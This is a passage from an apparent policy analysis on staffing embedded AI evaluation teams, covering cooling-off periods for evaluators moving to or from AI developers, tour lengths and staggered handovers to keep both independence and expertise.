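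The cost of a cooling-off period depends on the direction of the move. Suppose a team of 12 has three-year tours, so four people leave each year, and two of them want to join an AI developer. If each must wait six months and the evaluation organisation pays them meanwhile, it needs 12 more person-months of pay a year, which is one extra salary and affordable. If nobody pays them, good candidates may refuse to become evaluators.

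Delaying people who come from the companies does more harm, because they know how training systems work now, and some of that knowledge will be out of date in six months. The field is also small enough that a strict rule could exclude many of the best candidates. Letting them start at once but keeping them away from their former employer would protect independence and lose less expertise.

Tours of two or three years seem best for embedded evaluators. One-year tours would limit the friendships that can soften an evaluator's judgement, but in the estimate above they raise the team from 12 to 15, because evaluators spend a quarter of each tour learning. Some advisers in the EU's Kosovo mission needed their whole one-year tour to become fully effective, and evaluators who took that long would leave just as they reached that point.

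Tours should also end at different times. If four of 12 people leave each year and each overlaps with a successor for a month, the team loses four person-months a year to handovers and always has eight members who know the company. If all 12 left together, the new evaluators would spend several months relying solely on the company's own staff to explain what they were looking at.
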